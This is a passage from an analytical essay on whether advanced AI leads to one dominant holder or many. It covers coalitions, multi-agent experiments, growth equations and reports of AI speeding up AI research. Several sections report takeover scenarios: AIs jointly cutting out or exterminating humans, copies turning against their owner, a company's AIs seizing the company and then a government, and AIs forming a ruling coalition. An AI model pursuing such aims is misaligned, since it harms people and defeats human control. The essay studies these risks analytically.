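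But customers may prefer the agent, because someone who wants to run a factory or a research project wants a system that remembers what happened last month and decides what to do next. Developers have since put most of their effort into general-purpose models, which they now sell as agents, rather than building a separate narrow system for each job. Even if Drexler is right about the design, one company could own all the services and keep them private. His argument supports a multipolar outcome only if the services belong to different owners, or if outsiders can buy them on similar terms.

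### Rivals that combine against the leader

Even if all these arguments are right, one holder could still be ahead. In an economy where larger holders get more resources and use them to grow faster, even a modest lead might keep growing until the leader can overpower everyone else. Many strategy games end this way when one person plays against the computer. Games between several people often end differently, because the other players see this coming and join forces against the leader.

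Suppose one holder has 30% of the world's AI capability and four rivals have 17.5% each. The leader is stronger than any one rival, but two rivals together have 35%. The leader is stronger than all the others combined only if it has more than 50%. It would probably have to double its capability in much less time than its nearest rival needs to catch up to get there before the others react. On this account, a lead does not become control as long as the rivals notice in time and trust one another enough to cooperate, even if none of them can match the leader individually.

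The arithmetic assumes that capabilities can be added together, and they may not be. Yudkowsky remarked in 2008 that four chimpanzees don't equal one human, although their combined brains are as large. A coalition of weaker AIs can pool chips, factories and weapons, but that may not be enough if the leader can think of things that none of them could.

Coalitions matter most when a multipolar world has few holders. With only a handful of rival AIs, the outcome depends on alliances, threats and treaties, as it does among great powers, and one defection can upset the balance. If there are billions, as in Hanson's emulation economy, no single system matters much, and the world behaves more like a market or an evolving species. Such a crowded world is harder for one member to conquer, but competition favours systems that put all their resources into growth over those that use some for human welfare.

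People could lose out even if no singleton formed. Yudkowsky told Hanson that it was much easier to argue that AIs wouldn't outrun one another than that they wouldn't collectively outrun humans. He argued that AIs with no built-in concern for people would all gain by agreeing to cut slow and defenceless humans out of the system. Hanson answered that AIs would need laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and that exterminating humans while preserving those institutions would be far from easy. His reply is stronger against a sudden massacre than against slow exclusion, because a legal system can survive many changes in who has rights under it.

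### Whether one agent could hold itself together

*God Hates Singletons*, a 2023 essay in Palladium, argues that even if an AI removed every external rival, its own parts would become rivals. A planetary AI would need departments for defence, industry and research, much as a state does. These departments might share the same ultimate values and still compete for the space and resources each needs to do its job. States can often make such factions cooperate by pointing to a foreign enemy, but a singleton would have none, so its factions would gain most by seeking independence from the centre.

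Uncertainty could also divide the AI. Suppose it doesn't know whether to base its economy on conventional factories or on self-replicating machines. It may be unable to calculate which is better and have to build both on a large scale. Different parts of the AI would then depend on each system, and their plans might conflict. The AI's values might also drift, because its success changes the world in which those values made sense. The essay compares this to the American idea of liberty, which seemed clear in the eighteenth century but has become harder to apply in the society it helped create.

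The essay bases a formal version of the claim on mathematical limits on self-reference, such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried and failed to find designs in which an AI could prove that its successors and copies would keep its values. This is the weakest part of the case, because failing to find a proof of perfect stability doesn't show that the successors and copies would abandon those values. People keep promises for decades without being able to prove anything about their future selves.

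The argument about factions is better, but it doesn't fully support the essay's conclusion. Bostrom's definition of a singleton allows for internal conflict, and large states have kept control for centuries despite rivalry between their departments. Copies of one AI might also agree more easily than human officials do, since they can exchange information much faster. And if a singleton did break up, it would do so after its takeover, too late to help anyone it had already removed.

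### How a multipolar period could end

None of these arguments rules out a multipolar period followed by a singleton. James Miller, an economist who contributed to the 2008 debate, suggested that Hanson and Yudkowsky were describing different times. Hanson was asking whether one group would dominate after the first brain emulations, while Yudkowsky was asking what would happen around the time of an intelligence explosion. If the two events were far apart in time, both could be right.

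Christiano's forecast has a similar limit. He predicts that the economy will double over four years before it first doubles in one year, but we can infer little from this about how many holders will still be competing when it doubles every month. The balance could end at that stage if the number of competitors fell, or if one made a discovery that the others couldn't copy in time.

Obedient AI would make it easier to organise a change from many holders to one. Carl Shulman pointed out that humans can stay rich in Hanson's emulation economy only if the emulations obey their owners. But that same obedience could let a state with many emulations use them to disarm other countries and set up a singleton.

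Many holders could also give way to one peacefully. Yudkowsky said that if no mind could improve quickly enough to take over, he would want emulations to set up a shared constitutional system under majority control. He feared that many independent powers would otherwise waste much of the universe's resources on defence and on racing to claim territory. Space could also give one holder a lasting lead without a treaty or a war on Earth. A holder that stopped the others from launching probes for long enough might end up with nearly everything beyond the solar system, because distance would make the regions it settled hard to conquer. Its rivals would still survive at home.

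## Whether intelligence gathers in one agent or in a group

The first assumption behind a singleton takeoff is that the skills that matter gather in one agent. Evans and colleagues argued against this in *Science* in March 2026, basing their case on the claim that intelligence has always belonged mainly to groups.

### Intelligence as a social product

According to Evans and colleagues, earlier jumps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds, not from better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the social group rather than the difficulty of the habitat. Language let each generation build on the last, and writing, law and bureaucracy produced institutions that outlast their members. The essay gives the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding the economy they helped to run, so the system was in practice more intelligent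 than he was. The essay treats AI as the next step in this series because language models learn from what people have written to one another.

*Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality* describes a mathematical model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich in which people in small and large populations are equally good at learning complex skills from one another. Small populations still tend to lose skills while large ones keep improving, because skill varies more in a large population. Suppose everyone copies the best toolmaker, and nearly all of them end up slightly worse than the original, but one learner in a hundred ends up better. A band of 20 then has only an 18% chance of producing anyone better than the original in a given generation. In a population of 1,000, about ten people surpass the original, and the next generation can copy them.

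This is a good explanation of why isolated groups of clever people can have simple tools, but it applies less well to AI. Software can be copied exactly, so a small group of AI systems doesn't gradually lose knowledge. Innovation also depends on a population's effective size, which depends on how diverse it is. A million copies of one model may add little diversity, so they may not count as a large population.

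Larger human populations don't reliably make more progress either. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, cultural complexity tends to rise with the logarithm of population, so each tenfold increase in people adds about the same amount. Music and language don't clearly evolve faster in larger populations, and large groups are sometimes less innovative than small ones. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), a short reply to the *Science* essay, adds that groups can also make their members stupider. If this effect now roughly cancels out the benefits of being in a group, connecting AI agents to one another won't achieve much. The reply doesn't measure the benefits or the harm, but its caution about analogies with human society is justified, because developers may soon build AI groups that work quite differently.

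### Patchwork AGI

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, in which general intelligence first appears in a network of AI agents that each lack some of the necessary skills. To write a financial report, for example, one agent might ask a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends. It would then combine the results, although none of the four could have written the report alone.

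The argument is partly economic. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough, and specialised agents cover the tasks those models don't, much as in Drexler's account of AI services. Common communication standards let these agents find one another and exchange work. General intelligence might then emerge gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better program for distributing tasks. It could also go unnoticed, because there would be no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve a broad range of problems that none of their members can solve alone.

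Part of their case has weakened. They pointed out that most models could only complete software tasks that take a person less than three hours. The best models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so there is less that a group can do and a single model can't. The argument from cost still stands, since a cheap specialist can be worth using even when a general model could do the same job.

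The hypothesis also doesn't specify who owns the agents. The four that write the financial report could belong to four companies or to one. Tomašev and colleagues note that the members of such a group might all be copies of one base model, which would make conflicts between them less likely. Whoever owns the program that distributes the work would also have unusual power over the other owners, because that program controls which agents get work.

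### Debate inside one model

Evans and colleagues also argue that a single AI model already contains a kind of society. Their evidence is *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote. The study tested six models on 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects. Two, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The other four are ordinary chat models.

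Another AI model read the chains of thought and counted behaviours typical of conversation, such as asking and answering questions, changing perspective and reconciling opposing views. Even after allowing for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions and answers than that of DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective. The differences between QwQ-32B and its chat counterpart were even larger.

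The researchers then tested whether these habits improve the answers. In a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, they found an internal feature that becomes active at conversational expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!". When they strengthened this feature, the model's accuracy on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Suppressing it reduced accuracy to 23.8%.

In another experiment, a small model was trained on the same kind of puzzle and rewarded only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and it began to question itself and compare approaches without being rewarded for it. Models that had first learned from example dialogues also improved faster than models that had first learned from monologues. After 40 training steps, the dialogue group solved about 38% of the puzzles and the monologue group about 28%.

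These results are fairly good evidence that a model reasons better when it argues with itself, but weaker evidence that it contains a group. Strengthening the surprise feature also made the model check its results much more often, which helps in a puzzle that requires trying many combinations. The study's statistical analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the gain to checking and similar habits, but this doesn't show that the rest came from anything like a conversation between different minds. The study explicitly leaves open whether the model is a group or one mind imagining a group.

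Whether a model reasons as one agent or as a group of voices does not change the number of holders, because all the voices come from one set of weights. Whoever controls those weights can copy, retrain or switch off all the voices together.

### Teams against single agents

Another way to test the social view is to give the same work to one AI agent and to a team. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) did this in 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In some teams, the members worked separately and a program merged their results. In others, they debated, answered to a coordinator, or did both. Each team had the same tools, instructions and total step limit as a single agent.

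| Type of task | Single agent's success rate | Change with a team, from worst to best type |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Software repairs | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, and they average −0.3% over all tasks and types of team. Teams did well at financial analysis because one member could read company filings while another followed the news. The Minecraft tasks consist of steps that depend on one another. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. A team assigned one member to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see.

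Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that teams of agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. If this holds generally, teams will become less useful as models improve, which would support the view that intelligence gathers in one powerful agent. But the rule is uncertain, because the statistical effect behind it disappears under a stricter correction, as Yang and Shi (2026) point out in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*.

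Yang and Shi tested the rule in about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. It lost even in the two cases where the rule predicted it would win. Without a spending limit, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as much text as the single agent typically did. However, the team was handicapped because its planning agent never saw the technical descriptions of the tools.

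There is a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do well on a fixed budget. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, base it on a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent can see, and M the messages that team members write on the basis of C. Then

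I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. An agent that makes perfect use of everything in front of it therefore never gains by passing notes to a colleague.

Real models don't make perfect use of long documents, so a team can still outperform a single agent by dividing up the material or filtering out distractions. Tran and Kiela gave single agents and five kinds of team equal amounts of reasoning on questions that require several facts. The single agent was best, or statistically tied for best, at every reasoning budget except the smallest.

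These experiments show how best to use a fixed amount of computing power, but a company in a takeoff has to decide what to do with spare chips. Once one copy of its best model is running as fast as the hardware allows, the company can use its remaining chips only by running more copies or training something new. If 1,000 copies lose half their effort to coordination, they still do as much as 500 copies that lose none, provided that the work can be divided.

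Coordination could get much harder as teams grow. The teams in Kim, Gu and colleagues' study had at most four members. On a set of web-development tasks, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that the cost per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose with more. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares AI teams to networks of computers, which also lose time when members hold inconsistent information or wait for the slowest one. Better organisation may reduce these problems, but it is unclear by how much, and nobody can predict the performance of 100,000 agents from that of a team of eight.

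Even if teams had won every comparison, this would not have been evidence for a multipolar outcome, because each team had only one holder. In each experiment, all the agents in a team worked on one task for one group of researchers, who could change or stop any of them.

### One mind and one holder

The same is true of most serious forecasts of superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at almost everything, and suggests a standard of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. A single superintelligence in this sense may consist of millions of running copies.

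Bostrom allowed for this in 2014. His book includes "collective superintelligence", which the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines as a large number of smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many general fields, far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, adds that such a system is especially good at work that can be split up and done in parallel. Bostrom's definition of a singleton also allows it to contain many agents. Showing that intelligence is social therefore refutes the idea of a single colossal mind, but a singleton is still possible.

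Evans and colleagues come close to making this point. They observe that a corporation or state consists of many people but acts as one agent, and they expect AI agents to copy themselves, divide a problem and then recombine the results. Yet they conclude that worrying about a "monolithic singularity" leads to policies against a technology that may never exist. This doesn't follow if the worry is that one company or government will gain control, because it could do so with many cooperating AI agents. Their own proposals reflect that concern. They want public AI systems to audit private ones so that power checks power, which would hardly be necessary if social intelligence were enough to keep power divided.

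A group of AI copies could also act together more easily than a human organisation. Genewein and colleagues point out that copies can share memories exactly and, if they have the same design, combine what each has learned into one update for all of them. An AI chief executive might also speak directly to every member of the organisation, whereas a human one needs layers of managers because there isn't time to talk to everybody.

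But copying might not produce everything that makes human groups intelligent. People gain from working together partly because they know different things. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether nearly identical models can gain in the same way or only by doing more work at once. They also consider a very different kind of group, a market of many specialised systems. Both kinds could be superintelligent, but they would distribute power very differently.

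### A thousand copies and a thousand agents

Suppose two groups of 1,000 agents start out equally good at research. One group consists of copies of a single model, which share their weights, memory and owner, and the other has 100 agents from each of ten companies.

The owner of the first group can move all 1,000 copies from medicine to chip design in an afternoon, or let one of the copies make that choice. To do the same, the second group needs an agreement between ten companies, each of which can refuse. A program may distribute the second group's daily work, but it has only the authority the companies have given it.

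The groups also differ in who keeps the gains. Suppose each agent discovers one improvement a month that makes every agent using it 0.01% more productive. If the copies share 1,000 different improvements, they become about 10.5% more productive in a month (1.0001¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.105). A company in the second group that shares discoveries only among its own 100 agents gains about 1%. The ten companies could also gain 10.5% by pooling their discoveries, but none would gain an advantage over the others.

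This advantage depends on the copies having different ideas. If they are so alike that they find only 100 different improvements in total, they also gain 1%. An owner would therefore have a reason to give its copies different tasks, information and training.

Suppose members disagree about which of two chip designs to build. The owner of the copies can test both designs, choose one, and replace any copy that refuses to cooperate. The owner would probably need to step in, because AI teams don't settle such questions well on their own. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams underperformed by 6.3% to 41.1% even when they knew which member was the expert. They tended to compromise instead of following the expert's advice, and larger teams did so more. Compromising does give a team some protection against a malicious member, but the team would lose that protection if one copy always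 had the final word.

If two companies disagree, they can bargain, go to court or split up. A company that leaves takes its 100 agents and everything they have learned, and continues as a competitor. The other 900 agents may be more capable in total, but they can't simply replace the ones that left. The ten companies would become one holder only if they formed a coalition that could make binding decisions and punish any member that defied them.

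Counting owners can also be misleading. If all ten companies rent their agents from the same developer, that developer can change or withdraw the model, so the group may depend on one holder. Conversely, if a developer sells copies of its model to 1,000 customers who each run one on their own machines, the copies have identical weights but 1,000 holders.

### Control without a single mind

The first assumption therefore requires unified control but not a single mind. One holder must be able to direct the group, keep its discoveries and stop members from leaving with them. A single agent with coherent goals would meet these conditions almost automatically, but so could a company with a million obedient copies of an AI.

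But the copies might not stay obedient. Copies that work on different problems for a long time may acquire different goals, and selection could favour those that serve themselves. If they all united against their owner, there would still be one holder, but it would be an AI rather than a company. If they split into factions that the owner couldn't control, there would be several holders. Copies also share weaknesses, so an outsider who found a way to manipulate one might be able to manipulate them all. Ten independently designed systems are less likely to have the same flaw.

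The social view bears on the number of holders in another way. If the most intelligent groups need knowledge and skills that no single company has, an open economy of many different systems could outperform the leader's private collection of copies, and keeping everything under one owner would make that owner less capable. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* argues similarly about people that diversity offers more potential for innovation than a larger population or more accurate learning, but is also hard to use well. But a leading company could train its own specialists, or buy services from outsiders without selling them its best model. None of these experiments compared a large closed group of copies with an open group of rival systems, so it is uncertain how much capability the company would lose by keeping everything under its own control.

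Requiring only unity of control makes the first assumption more plausible, but it can make the next one less plausible. Someone who is 80% confident in each of the four assumptions would be 41% confident in the whole chain. If they become 95% confident in the first, their confidence in the chain rises to about 49%. But a company of people and copies can leak discoveries through its employees, customers and suppliers, which a single self-contained mind would not have. If this lowers their confidence that gains reach successors before rivals to 70%, their confidence in the chain falls back to about 43%.

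## Whether a lead grows or shrinks as AI progress speeds up

Whether faster progress widens a developer's lead depends on how steeply capability rises and whether its rivals speed up too. This is true even if the developer can use its advances to build its next systems before its rivals can use them.

### The growth equation

Many models of recursive self-improvement use the equation

dA/dt = kA^r,

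where A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is how fast it is improving, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r describes how strongly capability feeds back into further improvement. Doubling A multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^r.

If r is 1, an AI that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, so capability grows exponentially and every doubling takes the same time. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. At r = 0, for example, the AI gains the same amount every month however capable it is. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the equation gives infinite capability at a finite date. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to literally become infinite. The equation may still be a good description of much of the growth before it hits some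 limit.

Ideas usually get harder to find as a field matures, which might seem to rule out an r above 1. Ord explains why it doesn't, using a standard economic model of research:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, while β measures how quickly the easy ideas run out. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth is slower than exponential. If AI does the research, the number of researchers is L = CA, where C is computing power and A is how efficiently the software uses it. Doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of researchers the same chips can run. Substituting CA for L gives r = 1 + λ − β, so growth is explosive if λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.7, for instance, r is 1.3 when β is 0.4 and 0.7 when β is 1.

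In this version, A measures efficiency rather than intelligence. Ord regards the result as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

### Two projects on the same curve

Suppose two projects follow the same curve six months apart and share nothing. The follower reaches every level six months after the leader, so the clock-time lead never changes. The capability lead depends on r. This table gives the leader's capability divided by the follower's on three curves that all start at a capability of 1, with t in months:

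| Month | r = 1/2, A = (1 + t/12)² | r = 1, A = 2^(t/6) | r = 2, A = 24/(24 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 1.6 | 2 | 2 |
| 23 | 1.5 | 2 | 7 |

When capability doubles every six months (r = 1), the leader stays exactly twice as capable as a follower six months behind. When r is 2, the leader's capability is 2 at month 12 and the follower's is 1.33. By month 18 they are at 4 and 2, and by month 23 at 24 and about 3.4. Three days before month 24, the leader is about 61 times as capable. When r is 1/2, the follower slowly catches up in relative terms, but the absolute difference still grows, from 1.75 at month 12 to 2.67 at month 23.

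Explosive growth therefore helps the leader mainly at the end. At month 12, the leader's advantage is smallest on the curve that later becomes the steepest. Bostrom's example of explosive growth has the same shape. As Thorstad notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), intelligence in that example takes 7.5 months to double, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

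The advantage may also be temporary. If capability levels off at some maximum, an isolated follower on the same curve reaches it six months after the leader. The leader then has about six months to turn a very large advantage into control.

Ratios like these depend on how we measure capability. In chess, a 400-point advantage in Elo rating gives the stronger player odds of about 10 to 1. A program that goes from 2,400 to 2,800 points has improved by 17% if we compare ratings and tenfold if we compare odds. Ord points out that steady progress in Elo is linear in ratings and exponential in odds, and that researchers rarely agree on which scale is the natural one. The lead in clock time doesn't depend on this choice, because the follower takes six months to reach the leader's level on either scale.

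### When rivals speed up too

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a lead of four months to three years could be decisive even in a slow takeoff. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, so the leader would only have to keep the one it had. He thought the lead might even grow, since a known leader attracts money and talent, gets more data from its users, and can lobby for rules that hold back its competitors.

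He withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), because he had confused a lead in private ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has six ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival gets one new idea a month, it needs six months to reach the leader's present position. If everyone's pace then rises tenfold, the rival needs about 18 days. To stay six months ahead, the leader would need sixty private ideas.

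The same arithmetic weakens his example of the ten projects, in which the leader gains the use of 57 discoveries a month and each follower 56. After a year the leader is twelve discoveries ahead, but a follower gains that many in about six days.

Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. This changes if 90% of their acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally. The car behind no longer has to reach the same point on the road before it speeds up, so the distance still grows slightly but the time between them shrinks a lot. Published research and AI tools that anyone can buy are like this wind.

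The source of the speed-up is therefore crucial. Suppose that a certain AI system makes research ten times as fast, and that the follower is six months behind:

- If each project has to build the system for itself, the follower gets it six months later and stays six months behind.
- If the leader sells it to everyone at once, both projects speed up on the same day, and the gap shrinks to 18 days.
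- If the follower never gets it, the leader gains nine months on it every month. After a year, the follower would need nine and a half years to reach the leader's position.

A shorter lead isn't always less useful. A reader of Kokotajlo's review asked whether a decisive advantage depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo agreed that it might. Eighteen days at ten times the old pace still bring six months of ordinary progress, so the leader is as far ahead in technology as before. But the 2019 argument depended on the lead staying six months long through the speed-up, so that it would equal five years of ordinary progress.

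Kokotajlo still thought that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one company a decisive advantage. He expected spying and leaks to speed up less than AI research. He was unsure whether this difference would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads, but he thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely than in earlier technological revolutions.

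Money could help or hurt a secretive leader, depending on whether the leader is a company or a government. A company that sells nothing may survive on investors' money for years in an ordinary economy, but if AI makes the economy grow very fast, investors who own none of the growing businesses soon become relatively poor. A government could instead tax all the companies that profit from public AI and spend the money on a secret project, which could then use both the publicly shared ideas and its own.

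Kokotajlo's other concerns depend less on the size of the lead. Christiano had told him that a major power might well gain a large enough lead to win a war easily, but that a company probably would not. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He was imagining a company taking over the United States government through lobbying, activism and some illegal methods rather than by war, and he usually assumed that the company's AIs had already taken over the company. He had also come to worry that many powerful AI systems might turn against humans together and form a new ruling coalition, which could happen even if no developer had more than a small lead.

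### How long one round of improvement takes

The growth equation assumes that each improvement immediately helps produce the next. But a company has to design, train and test a better system before that system can do any research. Ord compares this to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to travel back. We can usually ignore steps that short, but a generation of AI may take months.

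Ord proves that capability approaches a vertical asymptote only if the lengths of all the passes through the loop add up to a finite time, so that infinitely many passes fit into it, and the capability gains add up to infinity. The length of a pass therefore has to approach zero quickly enough to keep the total time finite. Passes that keep halving in length, like the doublings Christiano imagined, shrink quickly enough. Passes that last 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, do not, because their total eventually exceeds any number of years.

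In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described how the time needed for each round of improvement might keep halving. If AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of the chips they run on, they need one year for the next doubling and six months for the one after that. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily short. Developing a new way to manufacture chips can take decades, and a better way to train a model takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but if the model doesn't change, these quick improvements probably run out soon. If there is a minimum generation time, only a limited number of generations fit into a given period and each adds a finite amount, so there is no asymptote.

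A leader can still pull away very quickly even though growth in steps never reaches infinity. Suppose that each pass takes six months and adds A² to the current capability, A, which is a stepwise version of the r = 2 curve. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 within two years. A rival six months behind is one pass behind, so the leader is 2, 3, 7 and then 43 times as capable.

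Ord considers a milder course quite plausible, in which each generation multiplies capability by about the same factor. Progress would start as an exponential at human speed, then accelerate as AI took over more of the research and the generation time fell. Once that time reached its minimum, progress would settle into a faster exponential and eventually level off. The ratio of capability between isolated projects would rise only during the transition between the two exponentials. If capability doubles every generation and the generation time falls from six months to two, a six-month lead grows from a ratio of 2 to 8 and then stays there.

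When capability grows exponentially, a project gets far ahead only if its capability doubles in much less time than its lead over the next rival. Suppose that training a successor takes three to six months and that each generation is 1.5 times as capable as the last. A company with a six-month lead is then one or two generations ahead, or 1.5 to 2.25 times as capable as its rival. With the same lead, it would be a hundred times as capable only if its capability doubled about every four weeks. The time developers take to produce a new generation is thus as important as how much each generation improves, and Ord suggests that governments might require developers to report it.

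Even a constant speed-up can be dangerous, because if AI made research ten times as fast, people would have to deal with ten years of progress every year. Ord also warns that self-improvement would widen the capability gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes everything. That is right if each project's speed-up comes from its own systems, but the gap may not widen if the rival can rent the leader's best system.

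### Whether fast growth can last

Thorstad, a philosopher, argues that there is too little evidence to expect AI to improve at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. He thinks that claims of much faster growth need unusually strong evidence, and that rapid growth often ends. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve to historical population data and predicted that the world's population would become infinite in 2026, but its growth slowed.

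One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. He argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than from whoever works on it.

This is a good argument against assuming that r is above 1, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. In the chip industry, one of Thorstad's own examples, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, yet chips kept improving exponentially because companies spent far more on research. An AI that makes its own software more efficient would automatically supply some of the extra research effort. In Ord's formula, the question is whether that is enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

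Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as slow as before, the whole process is only ten times as fast. Mines, power stations and chip factories take time to build, however good the software is. He adds that circuits are approaching physical limits, with transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. Constraints like these will probably slow growth, but perhaps not soon enough to matter here. A process that is ten times as fast still delivers Ord's decade of progress in a year, and the limit on chips may be far above what AI needs to outperform people.

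His last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources put into it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasts and protein folding. The number of transistors on the best chips increased about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. However, how fast intelligence appears to grow depends on the scale used to measure it, as Ord's discussion of chess shows. A linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning, and it is unclear which of the two measures better predicts how good an AI is at research.

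The philosopher David Chalmers claimed that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He pointed out that Alan Turing designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, is no guide to later stages. Ord reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, arguing that measurements over a limited period cannot show whether growth approaches an asymptote, because that depends on the whole curve. This applies to the sceptics' data as well as to Chalmers's example.

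Thorstad's objections are strongest against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude, which a singleton might not require. A leader that was ten times as capable as its rivals for six months could have its chance to become a singleton, even if it then ran into every bottleneck he lists. But if returns diminish early, followers catch up in relative terms, as on the r = 1/2 curve, and a small initial lead matters less and less.

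### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

In April 2026, the research group Epoch AI compared different curves with past data on AI progress in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, a new type of system. Faster progress alone therefore doesn't show that AI is causing the acceleration.

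Showing that AI helps programmers is also not enough. In a note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, considered why a large increase in code might lead to a much smaller increase in research. AI-written code may be twice as long as it needs to be. AI may also make people more than twenty times as fast at writing minor programs that they wouldn't have bothered with before and that are only 5–20% as valuable as normal code.

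Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant overall acceleration of its AI research. According to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, and the share of code changes that staff delegated entirely to AI agents had risen from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. The other 88% or so still needed human editing, and people still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training runs had failed. The company's index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, about 30% faster than the earlier 0.091, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, was above the trend, which the company attributed to greater investment and computing power.

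This is reasonable evidence against a large speed-up at Google by that date, but not against a modest one. A real increase of 30% can easily be missed in a few months of data, and the report's overall judgement relied on a survey of only twelve senior staff. In the same week, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors. His claim is compatible with the report's judgement, because a model can contribute to its successor without making it arrive much sooner.

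METR found a larger effect at Anthropic. Its researchers spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, and published their results on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it, although people still directed the research and mostly used AI as an assistant.

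Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's own reasons for caution. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In quick polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if the estimates were accurate, a company whose employees work faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion.

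Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by how much. He defended the deletions by saying that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Kokotajlo's argument is about private ideas of this kind.

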